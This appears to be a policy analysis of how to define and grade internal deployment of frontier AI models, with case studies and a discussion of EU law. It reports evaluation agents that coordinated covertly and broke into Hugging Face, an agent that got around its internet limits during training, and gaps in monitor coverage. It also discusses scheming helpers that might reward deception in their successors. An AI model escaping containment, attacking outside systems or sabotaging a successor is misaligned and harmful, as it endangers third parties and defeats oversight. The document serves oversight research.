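A company often uses a model both to learn about it and to get useful output. Anthropic used a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code, and the results became evidence in its safety assessment. But the employees using Opus 4.6 were doing ordinary engineering, and presumably kept much of the code. A reasonable rule for mixed cases is that use counts as deployment if the company would have wanted the output even if it had learned nothing about the model. This is stricter than California's rule for outside access, under which access doesn't count as deployment if evaluation is the *primary* purpose.

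A company could call ordinary work a test to avoid a duty, but a regulator could check that claim against the company's records. These should show whether engineers merged the model's code into the company's software or threw it away.

If purpose separates tests from deployments, internal deployment begins when a developer first gives staff access to a snapshot for work whose results the developer intends to keep. This was 24 February for Mythos Preview and some time during late-stage training for Opus 4.6. Formal approval is useful evidence of the date, but deployment can begin without it.

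The purpose test doesn't measure danger, because an agent that tries to break into computers can do the same harm whether its developer wants the results or deletes them. An *exposure test* addresses this by measuring whether the model can affect anything outside the test environment. A model that answers exam questions on a sealed computer has almost no exposure, but the same model has a great deal if testers connect it to the company's live code, even if they intend to discard everything it writes.

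### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of an evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved, Internal Model 1, as an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. OpenAI had first referred to a "pre-release model", apparently the same one, and that term suggested that customers would eventually get it.

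In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because METR's data was missing a small fraction of the activity, and the investigators had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it.

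The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents took over part of an application that another company's customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

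Under the purpose test, this evaluation was not a deployment because the flags had no value outside it. In many cases, there may have been nothing to find. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If OpenAI's researchers were also using Internal Model 1 for their daily work, they had already deployed it internally through that use, not through the evaluation.

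The exposure test has two possible results because "can affect" could refer to what the agents can affect by design or in practice. OpenAI had designed the evaluation so that the agents couldn't reach the internet, which would mean they had no exposure, but in practice they could reach several companies.

Whether OpenAI treated something as a test or as ordinary internal use also affected which safeguards it applied. It was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of agents in most of its internal coding work, but it didn't run them on this evaluation, in which it asked agents to hack into software. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the July version might have done worse. The evaluation also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that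 ChatGPT's customers get. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, these could make the model more than 100 times less prone to compromising infrastructure.

### The training run of 20 September

Two months later, a smaller incident happened during the training of an internal research model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, it got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached another company's public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

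The incident had much larger consequences inside OpenAI than outside it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and that there was confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its systems further.

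The purpose test again gives a clear answer. This was training, because OpenAI wanted a graded attempt the model could learn from and didn't need to know who had written the blog post. The exposure test is split as before, because OpenAI intended the agent to have no live internet access but the agent had some in practice.

OpenAI's safety case for this run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI had therefore accepted that a training run can need its own safety case, even when nobody is deploying the model.

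### Does the exposure test turn every accident into a deployment?

If a model is deployed whenever it can affect the outside world, every containment failure is a deployment. This is a serious objection to defining deployment by exposure, because deployment is normally something a company decides to do, and nobody at OpenAI decided to give Internal Model 1 access to Hugging Face. The definition would also put one agent's questions to a chatbot in the same category as an attack by 700 agents.

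Timing is an even bigger problem. Suppose a law requires a risk assessment before deployment. A developer that had made every reasonable effort to isolate a model would learn only after the model got out that the assessment had been due, so the requirement could not have guided its actions beforehand.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an incident like the one at Hugging Face resembles a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. He was explaining why internal use can endanger outsiders, but the comparison also supports the objection, because an aircraft on a test flight has not yet entered service, however serious the crash.

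A defender of the exposure test could reply that the test should depend only on what a developer can know in advance. Testers who connect an agent to live company systems know before they start that it will be exposed. Under this version of the test, accidental exposure isn't deployment, and a developer can tell when its duties begin.

But the developer's knowledge is sometimes unclear as well. OpenAI acknowledged that in late May, more than a month before the attack, one of its teams had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission. The company's security staff made repairs in early July, before the evaluations resumed, but the leaders responsible didn't understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI as a whole therefore had reason to doubt that its agents were isolated, even if the people in charge of the response did not.

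Even so, it would be odd to call the July evaluation a deployment for this reason. A test flight in an aircraft with a known fault is reckless, but it is still a test flight. The objection rules out defining deployment by exposure, even if the definition considers only what the developer knew. Exposure can still help determine how carefully a company must run a test. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by requiring monitors on all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

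Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that the Hugging Face incident seemingly wouldn't be reportable in California, New York or Illinois. Broadening "deployment" to include evaluations like this one wouldn't change that in California or New York, where the duty to report doesn't depend on deployment.

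## How to grade levels of internal access

A regulator who knows that a company has deployed a model internally still doesn't know how much the company uses it. Suppose ten researchers at one company use a new model for two days to write code, while all 3,000 employees at another use a similar model every working day for six months. Most definitions count both as internal deployment, although the first involves 20 person-days of use and the second about 375,000. A law that imposes the same duties on both companies will be either too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

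A scale for internal access has to measure both how much people use a model and how much damage a single use could do. Counting person-days measures only the first. Ten researchers would need much closer attention if their model could rewrite the company's training code than if it could only answer questions.

### Seven criteria

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They divide what developers should disclose about internally deployed models into four categories:

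- *Capabilities*: how the models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and where they are far ahead, for example in hacking.
- *Usage*: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work people check.
- *Safety mitigations*: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors.
- *Governance*: which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how staff report incidents.

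Capability is a property of the model, not a level of access, though any level of access is riskier with a more capable model. The other three categories, combined with three earlier works on internal deployment, suggest seven criteria for grading access. The table separates what these works propose from what one has to infer.

| Criterion | What a company could log | Who proposes or describes it | What is inferred |
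|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People at each level of access, with their teams and seniority | Stix and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues; Delaney and colleagues | Nothing important |
| Duration | Dates on which each level of access opened and closed | Charnock and colleagues considered it but gave it lower priority | Its use for grading |
| Volume of use | Computing used per day, and its share of all internal use | Charnock and colleagues propose the share | The daily total |
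| Safeguards removed | Protections that customers' version has and the staff version lacks; people who can use the weaker version | Delaney and colleagues propose the count of people | The item-by-item list |
| Permissions | What the system may read, change and run | Stix and colleagues; Kwon and Casper; Delaney and colleagues | Nothing important |
| Human review | Share of changes that a person checks; longest time without steering | Charnock and colleagues; Delaney and colleagues | Time spent on each check |
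| Reach | Important systems that the model can change, directly or through other systems | Charnock and colleagues and Kwon and Casper describe high-stakes uses | Its use as a separate criterion |

Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few individuals such as the company's leaders. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of people who can prompt the model, people who can train it further, and people who can get at its weights. A single total would hide how many employees can copy the model rather than just chat with it. Having fewer users isn't always safer. Stix and colleagues point out that restricting access reduces the risk of unchecked use but also leaves fewer people who know what the model can do. If only the executives can use the company's best model, hardly anyone else is in a position to object to how they use it.

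*Duration.* Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company had and how long each had lasted, but decided that tasks, autonomy and monitoring were more important. That is reasonable for a short disclosure form, but duration still matters for grading because rare failures take time to appear, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. The company should time each level of access separately, since a small group may get a model before the rest of the staff, as happened with Mythos Preview.

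*Volume of use.* Developers can measure use in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internally deployed ones, averaged over the month before the report. This share stays the same if the company doubles its use of every model, so the company should also log the total. Publishing such figures might push competitors to automate their own research faster, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

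*Safeguards removed.* Kwon and Casper compare customers, who reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their use, with employees, who may be able to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each request). Stix and colleagues warn that an employee with that power could tell the system to always act in the employee's own interest. The log should therefore record who can change the instructions as well as which filters are off.

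Stix and colleagues sort permissions into reading, writing and executing, though they admit the grouping is imprecise. For example, a system with read access can see the company's code, while one with execute access can add its own code to the shared version without approval. Delaney and colleagues also ask whether a system can raise its own level of access. If it can, the rest of the log only describes the permissions it started with.

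*Human review.* Stix and colleagues describe three levels of use: helping lightly with someone's work, taking over part of it, and acting as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions. Charnock and colleagues measure autonomy by whether models usually work without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They also ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. This is one of the four disclosures they would prioritise. The others are how the models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety mitigations are in place, and which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond.

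Automated monitors can do some of the checking. Delaney and colleagues propose reporting the fraction of known bad behaviours that a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

*Reach.* Two AI systems with the same permission can differ greatly in reach. Permission to edit files matters far more in the code that trains the next model than in a scratch folder. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks is a good starting point for deciding which systems are important. Delaney and colleagues add high-stakes decisions, such as approving a training run, allocating computing power or clearing a model for deployment. The log also has to cover indirect reach. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system may call other AI systems or modify code that they depend on, so no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

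### Three invented deployments

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A company has three internal deployments:

- *Chat trial*: 20 researchers put questions to a helpful-only model, which can't do anything except answer.
- *Coding assistant*: 3,000 employees use a model with the same safeguards as the public version. It edits each employee's own copy of the code, and the employee checks every change before it enters the shared version.
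- *Research agents*: four engineers supervise 500 agents that can change training code and start training runs. The engineers check 5% of the changes.

| | Chat trial | Coding assistant | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 20 | 3,000 | 4 |
| Tokens per day | 1.6 million | 1.5 billion | 10 billion |
| Changes to code per day | 0 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Changes that nobody checks | 0 | 0 | 4,750 |
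| Rank by headcount | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank by permissions | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agents have the fewest users but the broadest permissions. A regulator who looked only at headcount would examine the coding assistant first and might never get to the agents. Counting each agent as a user would only move the agents up to second place. Ranking by weakest safeguards would put the chat trial first, because it is the only deployment in which staff can get answers that the public version would refuse.

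Adding the ranks doesn't solve the problem. The coding assistant has the lowest total (3, against 4 for the agents and 5 for the trial), so it would count as the most serious deployment even though a person checks everything it writes.

It makes more sense to give each deployment two grades, one for each threat that Delaney and colleagues distinguish. The first threat is that an employee misuses or steals a model, which depends mainly on who has access and which safeguards are missing. The second is that the AI system does something harmful, which depends mainly on permissions, review and reach. The chat trial would get a high grade for the first threat and a low one for the second, and the research agents would get a very high grade for the second. Longer duration and higher volume would raise both grades, because they give each threat more chances to occur.

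The example also shows a weakness in measuring review by percentage. To check 5% of the agents' changes, each engineer has to look at about 62 a day, which leaves less than eight minutes for each one in an eight-hour day. If the company raised the figure to 100% without hiring anyone, each check could last only 23 seconds. A log of the percentage alone would still show that every change was reviewed, so the company should also record the time spent.

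### What companies say about "broad internal deployment"

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a survey. By July 2025 it was asking which safeguards they required for "broad internal deployments". It asked three questions on the subject in its November 2025 survey and repeated them for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026.

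The 2026 edition defines two levels. *Broad deployment* means that "many teams within the company have access for normal use". *Development access* means that only specific teams or projects have the model, and they are actively testing or further developing it.

Five of the eight companies graded in winter 2025 took part in that survey, as Cumming (2025) noted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. They were OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. In 2026, Meta responded and xAI didn't. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

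| Question | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did outside safety tests finish before broad internal deployment? | OpenAI: after. Other answers: before; partly before | OpenAI: after. Another answer: before |
| What safety testing does the company require for it? | OpenAI: extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level. Other answers: no formal requirements; the same effort as for external deployment | OpenAI: still working on its evaluations and safeguards. Another answer: formal requirements, less strict than for external deployment |
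| Which safeguards does it require? | OpenAI: referred to its previous answer. Other answers: see below | OpenAI: referred to its previous answer. Another answer: see below |

In 2025, the answer "partly before" meant that the company had completed its outside tests for hacking, scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and situational awareness (such as a model recognising when it is being tested).

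One company said in 2025 that it filtered misuse while the model was running and gave staff helpful-only models only for a limited time and when they had a legitimate research need. Another had the same restriction on helpful-only models and kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. A third described a "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards that varied with the product and the type of harm. In 2026, one company reported four safeguards: filtering misuse, keeping logs, analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that could edit suspicious outputs.

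OpenAI said in both editions that outside tests ended after broad internal deployment. The tests therefore served as a check before public release but came too late to inform the decision to open a model to many teams. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

The other answers are harder to interpret. A company that requires "the same effort" for internal and external deployment might be very careful with both or careless with both. In 2026, OpenAI explained why a model with strong hacking skills makes internal deployment riskier, but didn't specify what testing it required. Five companies completed the 2026 survey, but its section on internal deployment appears to contain answers from only two. The respondents also changed between editions, which makes it hard to treat differences between the editions as a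 trend.

The survey also includes no check on whether the answers are true, and an accurate answer can still leave something out. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its monitoring system ran across all "standard internal coding agent deployments". A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI was monitoring all of its agents, but the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face that July had no such monitoring. It would have been more useful to ask which agents the monitors didn't cover.

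Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a developer's reports about internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record lets regulators confront them later if a claim is false. This deterrent works better for legal filings than for a voluntary survey, which a company can leave unanswered. It also requires someone to discover the falsehood, so direct examinations such as METR's are valuable.

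### Is employee-wide access a sensible threshold?

A rule could require a full risk assessment before a company opens a model to all its employees. A regulator could check whether the assessment came first, because opening access to everyone is normally a deliberate decision with a date. This step also greatly increases the number of people who could misuse the model and the variety of work they give it. "All employees" is clearer than California's undefined "extensively" or the terms for scale in developers' own frameworks.

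But the threshold would miss the most dangerous deployments. In the invented example, the four engineers could run their 500 agents indefinitely without an assessment. A small group of executives with sole access to the company's best model could also use it indefinitely without one. The threshold also means different things at different companies, since giving access to all 50 employees of a small developer reaches fewer people than giving it to one large team elsewhere.

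The Future of Life Institute's threshold of "many teams" is lower, and would cover a model that everyone except the legal department could use. It still wouldn't cover the research agents, because only one team of engineers uses them. Their use isn't quite development access either, because they are using the model to develop *another* model. A single team that relies on a model for ordinary work therefore falls between development access and broad deployment.

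Employee-wide access is therefore a sensible deadline for an assessment. The assessment should come earlier if, for example, a system gets permission to change training code, or anyone receives a version without the usual safeguards for purposes other than testing.

### Staying just below a fixed number

Any numerical threshold gives a company a reason to stay below it. Suppose a law requires a report when 500 people have access, when access lasts 30 days, or when people review less than 95% of a system's changes. A company could avoid all three:

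- *Users*: it gives 499 people access, or connects the model to an internal chat tool that has a single account but answers everyone's questions.
- *Duration*: it withdraws the model on day 29 and introduces a slightly different snapshot the next morning.
- *Review*: its agents make 100 changes to training code, of which people check 90. The agents then correct 100 spelling mistakes, and people check all of them. The review rate rises from 90% to 95%, although the same ten changes to training code went unchecked.

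Better counting rules would close some of these gaps. The law could count everyone who can get answers from the model, directly or through another tool. It could add up the days for all snapshots from the same pre-training run, much as the European Commission treats them as one model. And it could calculate a separate review rate for each important system, so that spelling corrections elsewhere don't affect the figure for training code.

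A company that stays under a limit to avoid an assessment can still become safer, for example by keeping its agents out of the training code. But a limit on the number of users can make the company less safe, because it might respond by giving fewer people much broader permissions. In the invented example, the company could satisfy almost any limit on headcount by replacing the coding assistant's 3,000 users with four engineers and many agents.

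A system can also become riskier through small changes, even if no one is trying to avoid a threshold. Delaney and colleagues don't think that adding one tool or updating a system prompt should by itself require a new report. But 40 such changes in a few months may produce a very different system, so they also want quarterly reports. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and want companies to report new privileged uses even if the existing safety case covers the risk. A company that stayed below every threshold would still have to describe what its models were doing four times a year.

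## Models that help train other models

Most ways of grading internal access count the people who use a model. But a developer can write a program that sends a model a million requests overnight and uses the replies to train another model, without any employee reading them. Stix and colleagues allow for this in their description of privileged access, which they think both individuals and AI systems can have.

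This kind of use is already common. Pistillo quotes a 2026 article by Johannes Treutlein and others reporting that Anthropic "uses existing Claude models to assist in the development of future generations". Kwon and Casper quote a stronger statement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

### Five jobs in the training pipeline

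Call the finished model the *helper* and the model in training the *successor*. The helper can do at least five jobs:

1. *Writing and filtering data.* Engineers prompt the helper to write training text, such as maths problems with worked solutions. They can also run existing documents through it and keep only those it scores highly. The successor then learns to predict the text that remains. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Stix and colleagues quote it, lists this among the ways companies use AI to develop AI: "to generate and curate training data".
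2. *Teaching.* The helper answers a large set of questions, and engineers train the successor to imitate the answers, or to match the probability that the helper gave to each possible next word. This is distillation.
3. *Grading.* The successor writes several answers to a question, the helper scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward, so the successor learns whatever the helper scores highly, including its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment that Pistillo cites, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave added a lie detector to the step in which answers get their labels. They wanted to know whether the trained model would become more honest or learn to fool the detector. According to their title, this kind of training "can induce honesty or evasion".
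4. *Testing.* The helper plays a user or an attacker, and staff study how the successor responds. The automated auditor in Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was a helper of this kind.
5. *Watching.* The helper reads what the successor does and flags bad behaviour. The Opus 4.5 monitor that checked some of Opus 4.6's work in Claude Code is an example.

A helper model can also design a monitor instead of acting as one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers gave AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, a simple script for a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve's improved designs closed about half the gap in test error between the standard probe and the best possible one.

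A model can change its successor's weights directly by writing training data for it, teaching it or grading it. When a model tests or monitors its successor, it influences what people decide to do with the successor, which can include training it further.

### The argument that this is deployment

Suppose a developer uses a finished model to grade a successor's answers. The grader is clearly operational in Kwon and Casper's sense, because it performs a task and the developer relies on the result. The purpose test leads to the same conclusion, because the developer wants the grades for training, not to learn about the grader.

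The purpose test can also classify the two models differently. When a company has one model test its successor, it has deployed the tester, because it wants the tester's findings, but not the successor, whose answers it wants only for what they reveal about that model. The testing is therefore both use of the first model and part of training the second. Kwon and Casper similarly describe internal systems that automate research as operational use and potentially development at the same time.

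The stronger reason to count this as deployment is that a helper's errors can outlast it. An employee who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may notice and ignore it. But if a grader consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, the successor learns to sound confident, and this affects every customer who uses it. Switching off the grader the next day doesn't undo this. Kwon and Casper make a related point when they describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because companies' internal choices shape the models that the public later gets.

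There is some experimental evidence that small faults in training data can have large effects. Pistillo mentions work by Jan Betley and others, who found that fine-tuning models on narrowly harmful datasets could make them misbehave much more broadly. They chose harmful data on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a helper model would produce such data by accident. Still, the result means a developer can't assume that faulty data on one subject will affect a model's behavior only on that subject.

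A worse possibility is that the helper introduces the fault deliberately. One of the main threats Stix and colleagues discuss is that a company could unknowingly use a scheming model to automate its AI research. Such a model could do damage as a grader by rewarding answers that suited its own goals, even without access to the company's code.

### The argument that it is not

Someone who rejects this view might point out that nobody consults the helper model. It receives text, returns text or a number, and affects the world only through a dataset. It is therefore very different from an agent with permission to edit files or start programs, or a chatbot that a malicious employee could ask for help with a cyberattack.

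This is a good reason to treat a grader as less dangerous than an agent, but the company is still using the grader. An engineer who writes a program to send a model a million questions is using the model just as much as one who types the questions by hand. When nobody reads the answers, the company also loses a safeguard, because nobody can notice a strange one.

A more serious objection is that this definition would cover too many models. If a model counts as deployed whenever it helps to train another, nearly every training run at a frontier developer involves a deployment. A company that runs thousands of experiments a year might need thousands of risk assessments, most of them for trivial data filters. Researchers would waste time on paperwork, and regulators would have trouble finding the important cases.

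A model that helps train other models counts as one deployment, however many training runs use it. A model that grades answers in 1,000 runs therefore needs one assessment, updated if its job changes significantly. The number of assessments depends on the number of different helpers a company has, which should be far smaller than the number of training runs.

A model that grades its own answers during training is harder to fit into this scheme, because no other model produces or depends on the grades. Calling this deployment would classify an ordinary training method as internal use. The exception in the first version of New York's RAISE Act sensibly covered training a model but not using that model to train a different one.

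A defender of the narrow view could also say that the successor is the right model to test, because any fault it has picked up from a helper will be in its weights, where a thorough test before release should find it. Treutlein and others offer some support for this in their paper's title, which claims that auditing before deployment can catch an "overt saboteur".

A model that sabotages its successor openly is easier to catch than one that hides it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained models with hidden bad behaviour and found that it could survive later safety training, and the first review of Mythos Preview missed its most worrying behaviours. The company may also use the same helper model to grade the successor during training and to test it afterwards. If the helper can't recognise a certain kind of deception, it will reward that deception in training and then fail to report it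 in the test. An outsider who knew which models the company used for which jobs could spot this problem, but one who examined only the successor might miss it.

### A spam filter, a grader and a research planner

The two arguments have different force for different helpers. The numbers in these examples are invented.

*The spam filter* is a small classifier that removes advertising from a collection of web pages. The company relies on it, and its errors affect the successor. If it misclassifies pages in a minority language as spam, the successor will perform poorly in that language. By the reasoning above, the company has deployed the filter, just as an office deploys a spam filter for its email.

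The spam filter can count as deployed without being considered dangerous. Stix and colleagues set aside most small, specialised systems, and California's law doesn't cover them. A rule about frontier models would therefore not apply to the spam filter, even though the company is using it.

Suppose a frontier model grades a million answers to train its successor, and it gives the wrong score to one answer in 1,000, always in favour of answers that hide a mistake. The successor is then rewarded 1,000 times for hiding mistakes. If staff check 1% of the grades, they will look at 10,000 and should find about ten of these errors. Ten errors in 10,000 look like an excellent result, and a reviewer might never notice that they all favour answers that hide a mistake.

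The grader needs permission only to read answers and return scores, so it would rank very low on a scale based on permissions. It would rank much higher on reach, because it can change the next frontier model. It should count as internally deployed, and an assessment of it should focus on systematic errors in its scoring rather than on what it could do to the company's servers.

*The research planner* chooses the next training experiment, so the objection that a helper acts only through data doesn't apply to it. Suppose it always finds a reason to postpone experiments on a new monitoring method. The company ends up with worse monitoring, even if no dataset contains an error and every experiment it runs is well designed.

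A model that plans experiments determines which options an engineer sees, even if the engineer approves each choice. If the model can also start the experiments itself, it becomes an agent that carries out research. Both uses count as internal deployment under almost any definition based on what a model does.

| | Spam filter | Grader | Research planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company rely on its output? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
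| Does a person see each output? | No | No | Perhaps |
| How can errors reach the successor? | Missing or unwanted text | Wrong rewards | Badly chosen experiments |
| Is it internal deployment? | Yes, but not of a frontier model | Yes | Yes |

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes in unusual detail an agent that helped to train its own underlying models. One part of the software assembles a prompt, and two Gemini models respond with programs. Flash, the faster model, supplies many ideas, while the more powerful Pro supplies better ones. Automated evaluators run and score each program, which then goes into a database. An evolutionary algorithm picks examples from the database for later prompts.

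Google DeepMind reported several results from inside the company:

- AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- It sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, another operation common in language models, by up to 32.5%.
- It found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average.
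- It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit design, and Google put the change into an upcoming AI chip.

The effect on training was modest, since a 1% saving cuts one day from a 100-day run. The two training figures together imply that the optimised operation had originally taken only about 5% of training time. The company gained more in engineering time, because optimising such an operation had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind reported all these figures itself.

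AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by improving the code that the training ran on. It did none of the five jobs, such as writing training data or grading answers. Charnock and colleagues would count this as a privileged task because it shaped the developer's infrastructure. It also counts as deployment under the purpose test, since Google kept the code and used it.

When Google publicly announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it had already used the system's scheduling rule in production for over a year, which shows how long such use can go unnoticed. By then, the rule could run without any AI model, so a regulator who asked only which models were active in the data centres would not have learned that an AI system had produced it.

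Errors were less likely to spread here than with a grader, because software can check whether a matrix multiplication gives the right result, the circuit had to pass correctness tests, and people can read and fix the scheduling rule. No comparable check exists for a grader's million judgements about which answer is more helpful.

Automatic scores still need supervision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how the researchers ran AlphaEvolve on a small scale, compared the score it had optimised with results on data it hadn't seen, and worked out why those results were worse before they tried a larger run.

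Google Cloud also offered AlphaEvolve to customers in a private preview in 2025, and Laurynas Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced its general availability in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Under a definition that requires exclusive access, Google's own use of AlphaEvolve may have stopped being internal deployment when customers got access, even though this did not change the work it had done for Gemini.

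### What the EU texts count as use

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks that general-purpose models could pose, including models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models". It doesn't specify whether the second phrase covers a model that grades answers in a pipeline run by engineers. The phrase appears beside self-replication, which suggests it refers to a model that trains others with little human control. The recital also states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend on its autonomy and access to tools, which would make a model that plans research a greater concern than one that grades answers. The recital describes risks and doesn't establish when a model has reached the market.

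The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Measure 7.1, as Pistillo quotes it, asks developers who sign the Code to describe how a model has been used, including its "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This covers all five jobs, because writing data, teaching and grading are development, testing is evaluation, and watching is oversight. The Code therefore treats this work as *use* of the helper, even if it also contributes to the successor.

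Pistillo takes Measure 7.1 of the Code as support for treating a developer's internal use as deployment under the AI Act, because the Code and the Act's definition of a deployer both contain the verb "use". The shared verb is weak evidence because "use" is an ordinary word, the Code is voluntary, and the measure concerns models while the Act's definition concerns systems.

Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe at a high level how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models or systems.

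These descriptions belong in a Model Report, which the Code requires only when a developer places a model on the market, as Kwon and Casper note. If a company also sells its grader, the grader's own report should mention the grading. A grader that the company never sells may have no report, and regulators would learn of it, if at all, from the report on a model it helped train.

### Is training a product a purely internal process?

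A company might use one model to grade its successor's outputs during training and never sell the grader. Whether the AI Act's rules for models apply to the grader may depend on Recital 97, which excludes "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product. Grading looks internal because nobody outside the company sees the grades. But it may also be essential to a product, because the grades determine how the successor behaves and the company sells the successor.

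The company could argue that the grader isn't essential, because people could do the same work. At three minutes per answer, grading a million answers would take 50,000 hours, or about a month for 300 full-time graders. That is expensive but possible, so on a strict reading of "essential" the exclusion might apply. The argument gets weaker as the number of answers grows, and it fails if the grader gives judgements that the available human graders can't match. On a looser reading, the grader is essential because the company relied on it to make this product, so the exclusion would not apply.

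AlphaEvolve's contribution to training would be easier to exclude if the Gemini models it uses weren't already on sale. Google could have trained Gemini without it in 1% more time, and the faster code was meant to speed up training, not to change what Gemini learned. Asking whether a process shapes a product's behaviour or only speeds up its training seems more useful than asking whether the process is internal, but the recital doesn't make this distinction.

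The developer could also argue that all of this is research. Training the successor is development work of the kind that Article 2(8) exempts, but the grader is a finished tool, so the exemption may not cover it. Kwon and Casper argue that the exception for scientific research doesn't apply in such cases, because speeding up the development of a commercial model is product-oriented.

A long chain of models would be harder to deal with. Suppose a company uses model A to write training data for model B, keeps B internal, and uses B to grade the answers of model C, which it sells. B's grading may be essential to C. If A's data was essential to B, then A was arguably essential to C too, and the same reasoning could extend to every earlier generation. Neither Recital 97 nor the Commission's guidelines set a limit. A regulator could reasonably count only the models whose outputs were used directly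 to train the product, which would include B but not A, though a fault in A's data could still reach C's customers.

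## AI agents that work inside the developer's own systems

Developers now run large numbers of AI agents, such as models that can both plan training experiments and start them. Definitions of internal deployment based on who can use a model fit these agents badly, because it matters at least as much what an agent can access, such as the company's code, its computers and other agents. Stix and colleagues' definition depends on whether a system is available exclusively for the developing organisation, and Meta's depends on whether a model is available only to its personnel.

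### From one question to a chain of agents

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a training run keeps crashing.

An engineer pastes an error message into a chat window, and the model suggests a cause. She decides whether to believe it and makes any change herself. A list of the people who can open the chat window describes this arrangement almost completely.

An employee asks an agent to find and fix a fault. The agent reads the logs, edits the code, runs some tests and reports back an hour later. She chose the task and can check the result, but she didn't choose the 200 actions in between. The list of people with access hasn't changed, and it doesn't show whether the agent could also have edited every other team's training code.

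An employee asks an agent to keep a run going for a month. Whenever something breaks, the agent starts a few helper agents, each with its own job, and some of these start helpers of their own. She doesn't know how many agents are running, and no person chose any particular helper, but the access list still has only her name on it.

Treating the engineer as the user of every agent in the chain is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, since they are all working on her request. But under this approach, an employee who uses a chatbot for five minutes and one who uses hundreds of agents for a month both count as one employee with access.

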